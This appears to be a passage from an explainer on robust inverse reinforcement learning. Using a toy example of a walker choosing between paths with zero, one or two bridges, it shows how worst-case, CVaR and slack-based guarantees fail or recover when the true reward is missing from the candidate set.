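All three measures now favour two bridges. The guide expects a return of at least 8 and no regret, but the walker gets a return of 2 and a regret of 3. Losing the true reward has also made the guarantee look stronger, because the best worst-case return has risen from 5 to 8. PAGAR's weaker requirement doesn't help. Both remaining rewards reverse the true reward's ranking of the paths, so neither is aligned with the task unless the walker would accept any of the paths.

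Lazzati and Metelli state this dependence in their robustness work, where the worst loss over the set limits the true loss because the true reward belongs to the set. If the set contains a reward close to the true one, a weaker guarantee holds. If no weight in the nearby reward is off by more than η, a policy's true return can fall below its worst-case return by at most η times the sum of the absolute values of its feature expectations. In the park, the nearest remaining reward is off by 3 on bridges and the path has two bridges, which accounts for the drop from 8 to 2. With a hundred features whose expectations are all 1, an error of 0.1 in every weight can reduce the return by 10.

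A posterior might include the true reward but give it a very low probability. If the crossing reduces that probability from 10% to 1%, two bridges still have the highest CVaR over the worst 20%, at 7.7, compared with 6.85 for one bridge and 5 for none. Over the worst 1%, the path without bridges has the highest CVaR. The guide therefore has to choose a fraction small enough to allow for how badly they might have misread the walker.

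Slack can also protect the walker without adding the true reward to the set. If the guide allows the weight on bridges to be as low as −2.5, the true weight of −3 is still excluded, but the worst-case returns become 5, 4.5 and 3. The guide who maximises worst-case return then chooses the path without bridges, which returns 5 whatever the weight on bridges.
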